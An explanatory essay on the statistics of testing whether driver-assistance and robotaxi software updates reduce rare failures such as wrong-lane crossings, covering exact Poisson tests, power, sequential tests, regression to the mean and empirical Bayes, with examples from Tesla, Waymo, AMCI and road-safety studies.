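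If we accept the count, the upper bound on the rate is one notable incident per 127,000 miles, which is a modest result. IIHS's figures for Waymo imply roughly 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles. A fleet with that rate would have a 61% chance of no such crash in 380,000 miles, and a fleet with six times that rate would still have about a 5% chance.

The miles may also have been fairly easy to drive. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* says the service areas in several cities were limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. It also says paid robotaxi rides totalled 2.5 million miles, so about 85% of those miles were driven with a safety monitor in the car.

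Elluswamy didn't define "notable", and the bound applies only to incidents he would call notable. By August, when Potter discussed the claim in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, Tesla had filed 22 reports of incidents involving its automated driving system. According to Electrek, 17 of them date from July 2025 to March 2026 and all 17 involved a car with a safety monitor in it, so they don't contradict the claim. At most five can come from the unsupervised miles. If all five did, Tesla had one reported incident per 76,000 miles, a higher rate than the upper bound we get from a count of zero.

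One later report is hard to reconcile with Elluswamy's description. According to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*, a robotaxi in Houston hit a stump and scraped its bumper, and Tesla recorded the driver as remote. The car was evidently moving. Tesla may have left the incident out because a person was driving remotely, because a monitor was on board, or because it considered a scraped bumper too minor to be notable.

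The 17 earlier reports show what kinds of crashes a company might consider minor. EVwire calculates an average speed of 5.9 mph. In one case, another driver ran into the back of a robotaxi waiting to turn left. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* lists two cars that clipped other vehicles' mirrors, one that hit a dog, and two that remote operators drove into a fence and a construction barricade. Two of the incidents caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

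In August a passenger posted a video of an Austin robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The car turns into a kerb extension closed off by flexible plastic posts, stops, creeps forward several times and then pushes through the posts. Nobody was hurt. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports that the posts had been there since at least February 2024 and suggests a mapping problem. The car stopped in front of the posts, so it had probably detected them before it drove through. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator approved that.

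The video shows a serious driving error that a company could leave out of a count of notable incidents, because the posts bent and the passengers were fine. The company could likewise leave out speeding in a school zone. The video appeared after the earnings call, so it doesn't prove that the July count was wrong.

The robotaxi that drove into an opposing lane in June 2025 hit nothing, so a count of collisions would not include it. If Tesla counts only contact with people or objects as notable, the 380,000 miles put no upper bound on the number of wrong-lane crossings, and there could have been 50 of them.

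Tesla's fleet had since driven one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, and almost two million when Tesla reported results on 21 October (MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026)). Two million clean miles would lower the bound to one failure per 667,000 miles. But Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes involving the Cybercab by mid-November. Some happened in tests with a driver at the wheel, and being in a crash doesn't mean causing it, so we can't simply divide the eight crashes by two million miles to get a failure rate.

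### AMCI's thousand miles

An outside tester can at least choose the definition before starting. AMCI Testing (2024), a firm that evaluates cars for the industry, drove more than 1,000 miles using FSD and had to intervene over 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. The car was a 2024 Model 3 with Tesla's newest computer at the time, and the test covered city streets, two-lane country highways, mountain roads and freeways in Southern California.

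AMCI Testing's drivers took over whenever FSD put the occupants, the public or other motorists at risk, according to *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards*. The firm wants regulators to agree on a standard definition of an intervention, since another tester might wait longer before judging a situation risky.

Chance has little effect on a rate based on 75 interventions in 1,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from one per 11 miles to one per 17. The choice of roads could matter much more, and AMCI's announcement doesn't break down the miles or interventions by type of road. If, for example, 60 of the 75 interventions happened in 300 miles of city driving, the rate there would be one per 5 miles, compared with one per 47 elsewhere. Freeway commuters and downtown drivers would then have very different impressions of the same software. In New York City, AMCI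 met challenges beyond those in Southern California (AMCI Testing's *Latest hardware and software are still suspect with excessive interventions* (2024)).

The 1,000 miles also combine two releases, 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, without a separate count for each. Testing in New York added a third, 12.5.4, so the software and the city changed at the same time.

AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, said FSD might handle the same intersection many times and then inexplicably fail. After ten clean passes through one intersection, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the exact 95% upper bound). By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 clean passes to bring that bound down to 1%.

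AMCI repeated the test in 2026, again over more than 1,000 miles but only in fair weather. In *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, Cannon (2026) reports that vehicle control was dramatically better but that errors in route planning, one cause of wrong-lane crossings, persisted. Cannon doesn't give the number of interventions, so we can't calculate how much the intervention rate improved.

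### What interventions count

A driver can intervene without a failure. The only disengagement on Roy's drive, for example, came when he touched the wheel by accident.

Failures also happen without an intervention. The ramp that Demaree's car hit was visible for eight seconds, according to Carscoops, and neither man took over before the impact. A count up to that moment would have shown no interventions. Drivers may also choose not to correct a harmless error, such as a turn into the wrong lane on an empty street.

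Both errors can change as the software improves. Suppose an old release would make 100 serious errors over some distance, and attentive drivers prevent 90 of them. The next release would make only 50 over the same distance, but drivers trust it more and prevent just 25. Interventions fall by 72%, but unprevented errors rise from 10 to 25.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn about this effect in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They consider it wrong to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety, partly because companies would then have a reason to improve that number instead of safety. They still find the number useful for planning tests. In a longer version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements.

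For a wrong-lane crossing, a tester can reduce the problem by separately counting completed crossings, interventions when the car was already heading into the wrong lane, and takeovers for any other reason. Deciding which interventions belong in the second group still requires judgement, but another person can check those decisions on video.

### Crowd-sourced trackers

Tesla doesn't publish its intervention data, so some owners log their own drives and pool the results. For versions of 12.5.1, the pooled data covered more than 14,000 miles and averaged 31 miles per disengagement and 174 per critical disengagement, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*.

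AMCI tested some of the same software and intervened once every 13 miles, supposedly only when there was a risk. If that is roughly what owners mean by "critical", AMCI's rate is 13 times theirs. Chance can't explain the gap, since the owners' data imply about 80 critical disengagements, with an interval from one per 140 miles to one per 220. More likely, the owners mostly drive familiar routes, judge risk more leniently, or are the kind of people who like FSD enough to log it.

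Trackers are more useful for comparing releases than for estimating a failure rate. If the same people drive the same routes and apply the same standards, much of their bias should cancel out in the comparison. Trackers also cover more places than any one tester can. But the people who log drives often change from release to release, and wrong-lane crossings are too few to stand out among all the other reasons for taking over.

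Enthusiasts' roads may be atypical for another reason. Business Insider reported in 2024, citing current and former employees, that Tesla prioritized data from Musk and well-known FSD users when training the software. If so, FSD may work better on their usual routes than elsewhere, and even honest videos from these users could mislead viewers in other towns about how well it would drive there.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

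In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how far a driverless system would have to drive to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. It started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. Tesla's two million unsupervised miles are less than 1% of that. The billions of miles that owners have driven with FSD don't count toward the total, because a human was supervising.

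One death on the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider this kind of proof hopeless because changing a single line of the planning software could introduce a new failure, and the mile count would have to start again. They also worry that a company could collect its miles on empty roads. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems and was proposing formal safety rules as the alternative, but their objection about software updates applies regardless of that commercial interest.

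Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the number of test miles needed by also using what engineers knew before the road test. Suppose a company is already 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, which means odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans, it needs odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio from the clean miles has to be only 19/9, or about 2.11.

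The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. It places the 90% exactly at the target rate, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. It places the other 10% just above the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because cars only slightly worse than humans are the hardest to expose by driving. After n clean miles the likelihood ratio is e raised to the power n times the difference between the two rates, so

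n = ln(2.11) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. But a company that started only 10% confident would need a likelihood ratio of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles, far more than RAND's figure, while one that started 95% confident would need no road miles. Much of the reduction in miles comes from the prior belief, so anyone who doubts that belief has no reason to accept the smaller number.

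Zhao and colleagues suggest some sound ways to justify 90% confidence. Engineers might verify a simple safety system, separate from the neural network, that can bring the car to a safe stop. They could also check how often similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to have dangerous faults. That confidence is harder to justify if one network turns images into a path and nothing independent checks the result.

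Of the three companies, only Waymo has enough driverless miles for these figures to matter. It had passed 220 million by the end of March 2026. El Español reports a pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, which would have taken Waymo past 275 million in the summer. That total meets RAND's requirement only if no one died in a crash involving Waymo's cars, and analysts would have to decide whether to count deaths that another driver caused. RAND's human fatality rate also covers all American roads, including fast rural ones, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo's total spans years of software releases, so it can't establish the fatality rate of the current one.

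Waymo has driven enough miles to measure more common events. Its rate of injury crashes at intersections is already so far below the human benchmark that chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Wrong-lane crossings should be easy to measure too. At five intersections per mile, the fleet makes about 250 million crossings a quarter. Even if only one in a million went wrong, that would be about 250 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12%. But Waymo would have to search its recordings for these failures and publish the number, which it hasn't done.

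## How much driving it takes to judge a fix

If Waymo's fleet made 250 wrong-lane crossings a quarter, the company could probably tell whether an update had halved them after about two weeks of driving on each release. A Tesla owner who has seen one such crossing could drive for years on the new release and still not know. More miles help in comparing two releases only because they produce more failures to count.

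### What to decide before driving

A tester first needs a definition of the failure that two reviewers would apply the same way. A reviewer can check on video whether "at least one whole wheel crossed the line dividing opposing traffic, in the junction or within 30 metres of it, while the car's own lane was clear", whereas "the car took the junction badly" leaves too much room for opinion. Two people can try out the definition by separately sorting the same 50 clips without knowing which release was driving. If they disagree about ten clips, and the real test may be decided by about ten failures, the definition isn't ready. Hiding the release keeps a reviewer who expects the update to work from judging its clips more kindly.

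The unit of exposure should separate how well the software performs from which roads the car drives. Vaicenavicius and colleagues split a failure rate into two factors: how often the car meets a hazard and how likely it is to fail each time. In their example, a car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those encounters, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. An update to lane choice changes only the chance of failing at each junction, while a new route changes how many junctions the car meets, so junctions crossed are a better unit here than miles.

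Each sample should come from one software release, on cars with the same cameras and computer. If a minor release arrives partway through, the tester has to end the sample and start another.

The tester also has to decide what "fixed" means. It could mean that the update halved the failure rate, cut it by 90%, or brought it below a stated level, such as one failure per 100,000 crossings. An engineer may be pleased with halving the rate, but a regulator probably wouldn't call that a fix if the failure is driving into oncoming traffic.

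The next step is to set a stopping rule, such as "drive 100,000 crossings on each release, then count". Without one, a tester will be tempted to stop when the figures look best.

A repair can cause new errors, so it helps to name a few other errors to count as well. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016), a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives an example from Scottsdale, Arizona. After the city installed red-light cameras, left-turn crashes at the intersections fell by about 40%, but rear-end crashes rose by 45%. Similarly, an update that makes a car brake whenever it is unsure of its lane could prevent wrong-lane crossings but cause rear-end crashes.

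### Five failures before the update, none after

Suppose a tester drives the same number of crossings on the old release and the new one, and the update changed nothing. Each failure is then equally likely to fall before or after the update, like heads or tails. If there are b failures before, a failures after and n in total, the Poisson model gives the chance of that split as

[e^(-m) m^b / b!] × [e^(-m) m^a / a!] ÷ [e^(-2m) (2m)^n / n!] = n! / (a! b!) × 0.5^n

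where m is the number of failures to expect on each release. It cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know the true failure rate. As *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains, this makes the comparison work in the same way for common failures and for rare ones.

If an update changed nothing and the cars drove equally far before and after it, the chance that all k failures came before the update is 0.5^k. For one failure, the chance is 50%, which is no evidence of a fix. Statisticians call this probability the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if the p-value is at most 5%. Four failures followed by none just miss that threshold, at 6.25%, and five followed by none meet it, at about 3%.

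*A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces the test to Przyborowski and Wilenski, who applied it in 1940 to a purchase of clover seed. A 100-gram sample contained no weed seeds before shipping, and another contained three on arrival. If the contamination rate had not changed, the chance that all three would turn up in the second sample is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A difference in either direction mattered to the buyer, so the test is two-sided and the probability doubles to 25%. Someone testing an update usually wants to know only whether failures fell, so a one-sided test is enough, provided the tester chose it beforehand.

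If some failures remain after the update, the tester adds the chances of all results at least as favourable. After ten failures before the update, at most three after it are significant:

| Failures before | Most failures after for a significant result | p-value | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5% | 86% |
| 9 | 2 | 3.3% | 78% |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6% | 70% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.9% | 50% |
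| 40 | 25 | 4.1% | 38% |

A significant result is evidence that the failure rate fell, but the real reduction may be very different from the observed one. If failures drop from ten to three, the observed reduction is 70%, but the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate fell by more than 2%.

Showing that the update at least halved the failure rate takes more evidence. If the new rate were exactly half the old one, each failure would have a one-in-three chance of falling after the update. The chance that all k failures would fall before it is (2/3)^k, which is below 5% once there are at least eight failures. To show a cut of at least 90%, the same calculation uses a one-in-eleven chance and requires 32 failures before the update and none after. Five failures followed by none are therefore significant evidence of some improvement, but not of a cut of half or more.

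### When one release drove further

Most testers have driven more on the old release than on the new one. If the update changed nothing, the chance that a given failure happened on the old release equals that release's share of all crossings. Suppose a tester saw five failures in 100,000 crossings before the update and none in 20,000 after it. Each failure had a five-in-six chance of happening before the update, so the chance that all five did is (5/6)⁵, or 40%. The tester would need a little over 82,000 crossings without a failure on the new release to bring that chance down to 5%.

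Zoox never said how many of its 62 lane crossings over the 101 days happened in the last 28, after its November update. If the fleet drove equally far each day, 11 or fewer crossings in those 28 days would have been statistically significant evidence of an improvement, with a p-value of at most 4.9%.

Standard statistical software can do these calculations, but different functions can give different results. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) compares two events in 17,877 units of exposure with nine in 16,674. One function gives a two-sided p-value of 5.03% and another gives 3.3%, because they define "at least as extreme" differently. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, which is consistent with the first p-value but not the second. Fay's package, *exactci* (2026), keeps the test and the interval consistent. A tester who tries both functions and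 reports the smaller p-value has loosened the 5% standard, so the plan should also specify which function will be used.

### How many failures a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size, and 80% is a common target. The table shows the expected number of failures on the old release needed to reach that power in a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, with the same amount of driving on both releases. The rows from 20% to two thirds follow from Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's calculations, and the last two use the same method.

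| True cut in the failure rate | Failures expected before the update | Crossings on each release, at an old rate of 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 290 | 2.9 million |
| One third | 99 | 990,000 |
| Half | 40 | 400,000 |
| Two thirds | 21 | 210,000 |
| 90% | 9 or 10 | about 100,000 |
| All of it | 7 | about 67,000 |

Detecting even a perfect repair takes about 67,000 crossings on each release, because the old release must fail at least five times before having no failures on the new one is statistically significant. With only 10,000 crossings on each, the old release would be expected to fail once, and a test of a perfect repair would give a significant result about 0.4% of the time.

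A rough formula gives the number for other cuts. If r is the new rate divided by the old one, the number of failures to expect before the update is about

6.2 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

The difference between the two counts averages m(1 − r), and chance moves it by about √(m(1 + r)). For the test to have 80% power, the average difference has to be about 2.5 times the chance variation. Squaring 2.5 gives the factor of roughly 6.2 in the formula. The formula gives an m of 37 for a halving, slightly below the exact figure, and nearly 1,200 for a 10% cut.

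Road engineers face the same problem. For FHWA's *Safety Evaluation of Centerline Plus Shoulder Rumble Strips* (2015), researchers planned to test whether grooves that warn drivers who drift out of their lane reduced several kinds of crash, including head-on crashes and sideswipes between cars travelling in opposite directions. Pennsylvania had only 0.06 of these crashes per mile of road per year. Detecting a 40% cut would take at least 672 mile-years of records from before the grooves were added (one mile-year is one mile of road observed for a year). Detecting a 10% cut would take 21,321 mile-years, about 32 times as many.

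At five crossings per mile, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year makes at most about 60,000 crossings. To show that an update halved the failure rate, that owner would need to drive for almost seven years on each release. Even a 90% reduction would take about 20 months on each to show, and AMCI encountered three releases during one series of tests. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 20 miles a day makes 100,000 crossings daily, so it could show a halving after four days on each release.

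More common events take much less driving to measure. AMCI's drivers intervened about once every 13 miles in 2024, so a tester with the same standards could show that an update halved the intervention rate by driving about 530 miles on each release. This makes interventions an attractive measure, although they could fall without a fall in wrong-lane crossings.

A better statistical method saves only a little driving. The exact test is cautious. In the halving example, its real false-alarm rate is 3.7%, below the permitted 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose an alternative whose rate is closer to 5%. It lowers the clover buyer's p-value from 25% to 8.8%, but showing a halving with 80% power still takes 40 expected failures, and showing a two-thirds cut takes 18 instead of 21. According to *Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012), full Bayesian models also need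 about as much data.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A tester who has to set the length of the drive in advance may keep driving long after the answer is obvious. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets the tester decide after every observation whether to stop. The tester names two failure rates, one that would mean the fix failed and one that would mean it worked, and keeps driving until the evidence clearly favours one of them.

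Suppose these rates are one per 10,000 crossings and one per 100,000. After n crossings with k failures, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

0.1^k × e^(0.00009n)

Each failure divides the ratio by ten, because a failure is a tenth as likely at the lower rate. Each clean crossing raises the ratio very slightly, because the two rates differ by only 0.00009. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the tester accepts the fix when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

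With no failures, the ratio reaches 19 at n = ln(19)/0.00009, or about 32,700 crossings. Each failure raises the number of crossings needed by ln(10)/0.00009, or about 25,600.

| Failures so far | Reject the fix if they all came within | Accept the fix after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32,700 crossings |
| 1 | – | 58,300 |
| 2 | 18,500 crossings | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 109,500 |

In this test, a single failure is never enough to reject the fix, however early it comes. If the new release's true failure rate is one per 100,000 crossings, it has a 72% chance of passing at the first opportunity. At that rate, the test takes about 40,000 crossings on average, or 8,000 miles at five crossings per mile. One person could drive that far, but it would take a long time.

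This is less than half the 100,000 crossings on each release that the before-and-after test needs for a 90% cut, but the saving depends on treating the old rate of one per 10,000 as known. If that rate was estimated from four failures in 40,000 crossings, the true old rate could easily have been as low as one per 37,000. At that rate, an update that changed nothing would have a 41% chance of completing 32,700 crossings without a failure.

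The test result is also less reliable for a release whose failure rate falls between the two named rates. A release that fails once per 25,600 crossings, a 61% cut from the old rate, has roughly an even chance of passing. A tester who would not be satisfied with a 61% cut should choose a stricter pair of rates, which requires a longer test.

In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) use a running estimate instead of two named rates. They describe the tester's belief about the failure rate with a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Roughly, α stands for failures already counted and β for exposure already driven. After k failures in n crossings, the parameters become α + k and β + n.

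A tester might start with α = 1 and β = 10,000, which represents a vague belief centred on one failure per 10,000 crossings. After 30,000 clean crossings, the probability that the rate is below one per 10,000 is 1 − e^(-4), or 98%. With one failure in those crossings, that probability would be 1 − 5e^(-4), or 91%, and about 7,400 more clean crossings would raise it to 95%. A different starting belief would give different numbers, most noticeably when there are few failures.

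Morton and colleagues also weigh the harm from failures during testing on public roads against what the manufacturer gains by showing that the system is safe. Suppose the manufacturer values that result ten times as much as avoiding one failure, and the cars have so far failed once per 10,000 crossings. In the simplest version of their model, with a single round of testing, a further round of more than 100,000 crossings can't be worthwhile, because the manufacturer would expect at least ten more failures. That limit is well below the 400,000 crossings needed to show that the failure rate has halved.

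### Looking too often

Wald's limits account for checking the results after every crossing. The ordinary before-and-after test doesn't, so someone who keeps repeating it will eventually find an improvement even if there is none.

Suppose a company runs the old and new releases side by side in equal numbers of cars, and the update changed nothing. An analyst repeats the exact test after every failure and stops at the first p-value of 5% or less. Within the first 20 failures, the analyst has a 9.9% chance of announcing an improvement. Testing only once, after all 20 failures, would reduce that chance to 2.1%. If the analyst kept testing after every failure without limit, a false announcement would become practically certain.

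Owners do something similar when they drive a new release for a week, then post the result if they find it better and keep driving if they don't. A tester who wants to check the results early can use Wald's test or divide the 5% among a few planned checks. With five checks, a limit of 1% at each keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

### Failures that come in groups

The coin-toss argument assumes that the failures are independent. If all five failures before the update happened at one junction on the tester's commute, and roadworks then closed that junction, the closure alone may explain the clean record afterwards. The tester has effectively seen one bad junction before the update and none after it, so the p-value is closer to 0.5 than to 0.03.

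Crash data behave this way too. Hauer writes in *Overdispersion in modelling accidents on road sections and in empirical bayes estimation* that accident counts in statistical models of road safety usually vary more than the Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion. If wrong-lane crossings always came in threes, a tester would need 120 expected failures before the update, instead of 40, to show that the update halved the failure rate.

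One remedy is to count each junction once. If nine junctions had failures only before the update and two had failures only after it, the tester can use nine and two in the exact test, regardless of how many failures each junction had. This loses some information about junctions where failures became less frequent but didn't stop. Spreading the drive over many junctions from the start works better.

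### Changes other than the update

Suppose a car fails once per 2,000 crossings at difficult junctions and once per 50,000 at easy ones. Before the update, 20% of a tester's crossings are difficult, so the car averages one failure per 8,600 crossings. After the update, the tester changes jobs, and 10% of the crossings on the new commute are difficult. The average falls to one failure per 14,700 crossings, a 41% drop, even though the car is no better at either kind of junction. Comparing the failure rate at difficult junctions before and after the update removes this error. Seasons can have the same effect, since a test in June includes few evening drives into a low sun.

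Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a clean record on one version, or in one city, counts as evidence for the next. In their example described earlier, a company that was already 90% confident of its design needed 69 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose it has driven those miles and then releases a new version. If it is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% certain, about 170 million more.

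The last figure is, counterintuitively, higher than the original 69 million because the company had a separate reason for confidence in the old version, such as a verified safety system, but is relying for the new version only on the claim that it is probably no worse. A company that could verify the new version's safety system directly would do better to start again with that evidence. A tester who counts miles from several releases as one record implicitly assumes with complete certainty that no update made anything worse.

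Mixing releases can also make the wrong update look like the fix. Suppose the first half of a tester's 100,000 "before" crossings came from a release that failed once per 5,000 crossings, and the second half from a release that failed once per 50,000. That would produce about 11 failures. If the latest update changed nothing, the next 100,000 crossings would produce about two failures. The p-value for 11 failures before and two after is 1.1%, so the latest update would appear to have worked, although the improvement came from an earlier one.

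Even with the same software, roads and season, a count can fall because people notice fewer failures. Suppose there are 30 failures on each release. Reviewers search hard before the update and find 15. Afterwards they believe the problem is solved, look less carefully and find six. The p-value for that drop is 3.9%, even though the number of failures didn't change. Publicity can also raise the count, as it may have done when complaints to NHTSA about FSD rose after the agency opened its inquiry. Using the same trigger to save clips from both releases, and mixing the clips before anyone reviews them, protects against much of this bias. It doesn't help if drivers have started to take over earlier, because they then prevent the failures that would have been counted.

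### Regression to the mean

Choosing where to look because of past failures causes a less obvious error. Take 1,000 intersections, each with 0.1 expected failures a month. The chance of two or more at any one of them is

1 − e^(-0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 0.0047

so about five intersections will show two or more failures in a given month. They look like five dangerous places, with at least ten failures among them. In the next month each still has 0.1 expected failures, or 0.5 for all five together, and there is a 61% chance that none of them has any. Nobody fixed anything.

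If an engineer had sent out a map correction for those five intersections between the two months, ten failures followed by none would give a p-value of 0.1%. That result would be misleading, because the exact test assumes that nobody chose the intersections for their high counts. After an unusually high count, the next one tends to be closer to average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Srinivasan and colleagues demonstrate the effect with ten years of simulated crashes at sites where nobody changed anything. At the 50 sites with the most crashes in the first five years, crashes fell from 338 to 237 in the next five, an apparent cut of 30%. At the 100 sites with the fewest, crashes rose from 355 to 459, which would have looked like a serious deterioration.

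Real road treatments show the same pattern. The *Road Safety Manual* from PIARC, the World Road Association, describes a 1998 study by Mountain, Maher and Fawaz of more than 900 treated sites with 13,612 crashes. Crashes appeared to fall by 43%, but the researchers estimated that 23 percentage points came from the treatments and the other 20 from regression to the mean. New street lighting seemed to cut crashes by 27%, but its real effect was only about 5%. For mini-roundabouts, almost all of the apparent 68% cut was real.

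Mountain and colleagues separated the two effects by using the lag period, the time between the choice of a site and the start of the work. The site was still untreated then, so the treatment couldn't have caused any fall in crashes.

Owners of driver-assistance software often have a lag period too, between seeing a failure and getting the next release. Someone who sees a wrong-lane crossing, waits for the update and then drives 2,000 clean crossings may feel that it worked. At a rate of one failure per 10,000 crossings, there is an 82% chance of 2,000 clean crossings even if the update did nothing. The "before" sample should exclude the failure that prompted the test and cover only driving on the old software between that failure and the update. Many testers will find no failures in that sample, which leaves them nothing to compare the new release with.

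### Comparison groups and empirical Bayes

Road-safety researchers account for outside changes by also counting crashes at similar, untreated sites. The same method can work for software if some cars stay on the old release. Suppose failures fall from 20 to eight in the updated cars and from 50 to 40 in the others over the same period, perhaps because the evenings got lighter. Without the update, failures in the updated cars would also have fallen by about 20%, to 16. The update therefore cut failures by about half, which is less than the 60% fall in the raw counts.

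As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, a comparison group doesn't remove regression to the mean if someone chose the treated sites for their bad records. The usual remedy is a method called empirical Bayes. British researchers introduced it to road safety in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021). It combines a site's own count with the average for similar sites:

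expected failures = w × group average + (1 − w) × site's own count

In the simplest version, w is the group's average count divided by the variance of its counts. If the intersections are all equally risky, the variance equals the average under the Poisson model and w is 1. The estimate for each intersection is then the group average, 0.1 a month, whatever happened there last month. The more the intersections differ in risk, the larger the variance and the more weight each intersection's own record gets.

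Suppose the monthly failure counts at 1,000 similar intersections average 0.1 and have a variance of 0.12. Then w is 0.1/0.12, or 0.83. For an intersection with two failures last month, the estimate is 0.83 × 0.1 + 0.17 × 2, or about 0.42 failures a month, which is about four times the average but far below the two observed.

Suppose ten such intersections have 20 failures among them. Engineers correct the map, and the next month there are three failures, an 85% drop in the raw count. Empirical Bayes gives 4.2 expected failures without the correction, so the apparent reduction from the correction is 28%. Even if the correction did nothing, there would be about a 40% chance of three failures or fewer.

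Hauer's full method also adjusts for traffic and for trends over time. In Srinivasan and colleagues' simulation, it reduced the false 30% cut at the 50 worst sites to about 1%. They also describe 89 curves in Connecticut where engineers had improved the signs and markings. A simple comparison showed 42% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths, while empirical Bayes showed 25% fewer. A method that adjusted only for traffic gave a larger cut than empirical Bayes in 23 of 31 comparisons from seven studies.

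*Crash Frequency Models Part 2* mentions the statistical objection that analysts who apply empirical Bayes often use the same crashes both to estimate the group average and to update the estimate for each site. The preprint *Reliable crash analysis* calls empirical Bayes the currently preferred method but says that it needs complex, custom-built analysis and may not perform best. To apply it to wrong-lane crossings, an analyst also needs failure counts for hundreds of similar junctions, which only the companies have.

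Companies could also run a better test than road engineers usually can. PIARC calls random allocation the gold standard, because sites chosen at random for treatment don't tend to start with worse records than the others, and outside changes affect both groups equally. Road authorities rarely do it because they find it hard to justify leaving a dangerous site untreated. A company that releases software in stages could choose the first cars at random, instead of starting with employees or keen owners, and count failures in both groups over the same few days. The same objection applies, because to have an 80% chance of showing a 90% cut in wrong-lane crossings, the company would have to let cars on the old release make nine or ten more of them, most of which the update would have prevented.

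## Repeating the failure on site, in replay and in simulation

A tester who knows where a car failed can drive the new release through the same intersection, run it on a recording of the failure, or rebuild the scene in a simulator and repeat it thousands of times. These methods need far less driving than waiting for another nine or ten failures on open roads, because they concentrate on situations in which the old release often failed. However, a good result is harder to generalize to other intersections.

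### Back to the same intersection

As with the rule of three, the tester needs enough clean passes, n, to bring (1 − p)ⁿ below 5%, where p is now the old release's failure rate at that one intersection.

| Old release's failure rate at the site | Clean passes needed | Time at four minutes a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 200 hours |

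Retesting on site therefore works best when the failure is tied to a particular place and happened often with the old release. The test drives also have to reproduce the original conditions, such as the approach lane and the time of day.

Testers usually estimate the old release's failure rate from only a few passes. If it failed on three of six, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 12% to 88%. At 12%, an unchanged release would have a 53% chance of five clean passes. A one-sided Fisher's exact test compares the two sets of passes directly. Three failures in six passes followed by none in five give a p-value of 12%, while five in ten followed by none in ten give 1.6%. A tester should therefore make plenty of passes on the old release before installing the update, and leave the failure that prompted the test out of the count.

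### Driving both releases in pairs

A company can run both releases at once. Two cars with the same cameras and computer, one on each release, drive through the same intersections a minute apart and take turns going first. Each pair of passes then has nearly the same light, traffic and road markings. Suppose 200 pairs give these results:

| | New release succeeds | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
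| Old release succeeds | 180 | 2 |
| Old release fails | 12 | 6 |

In 186 pairs both releases did equally well or equally badly, so those pairs don't help to choose between them. If the releases were equally good, each of the other 14 pairs would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at most two would favour the old release is

(1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.6%

This is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Without pairing, the tester would have 18 failures on one release and eight on the other, and the exact test for two separate counts gives a p-value of 3.8%. Pairing makes the evidence stronger because it removes the six cases that both releases failed.

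As with the earlier exact test, this p-value is far too low if most of the failures came from one junction.

### Intersections the engineers never saw

An update can pass every retest because engineers corrected the map at the tested sites or trained the network on recordings from them. To check whether a repair works elsewhere, a company can leave some intersections out of the map corrections and training data, then test the update there.

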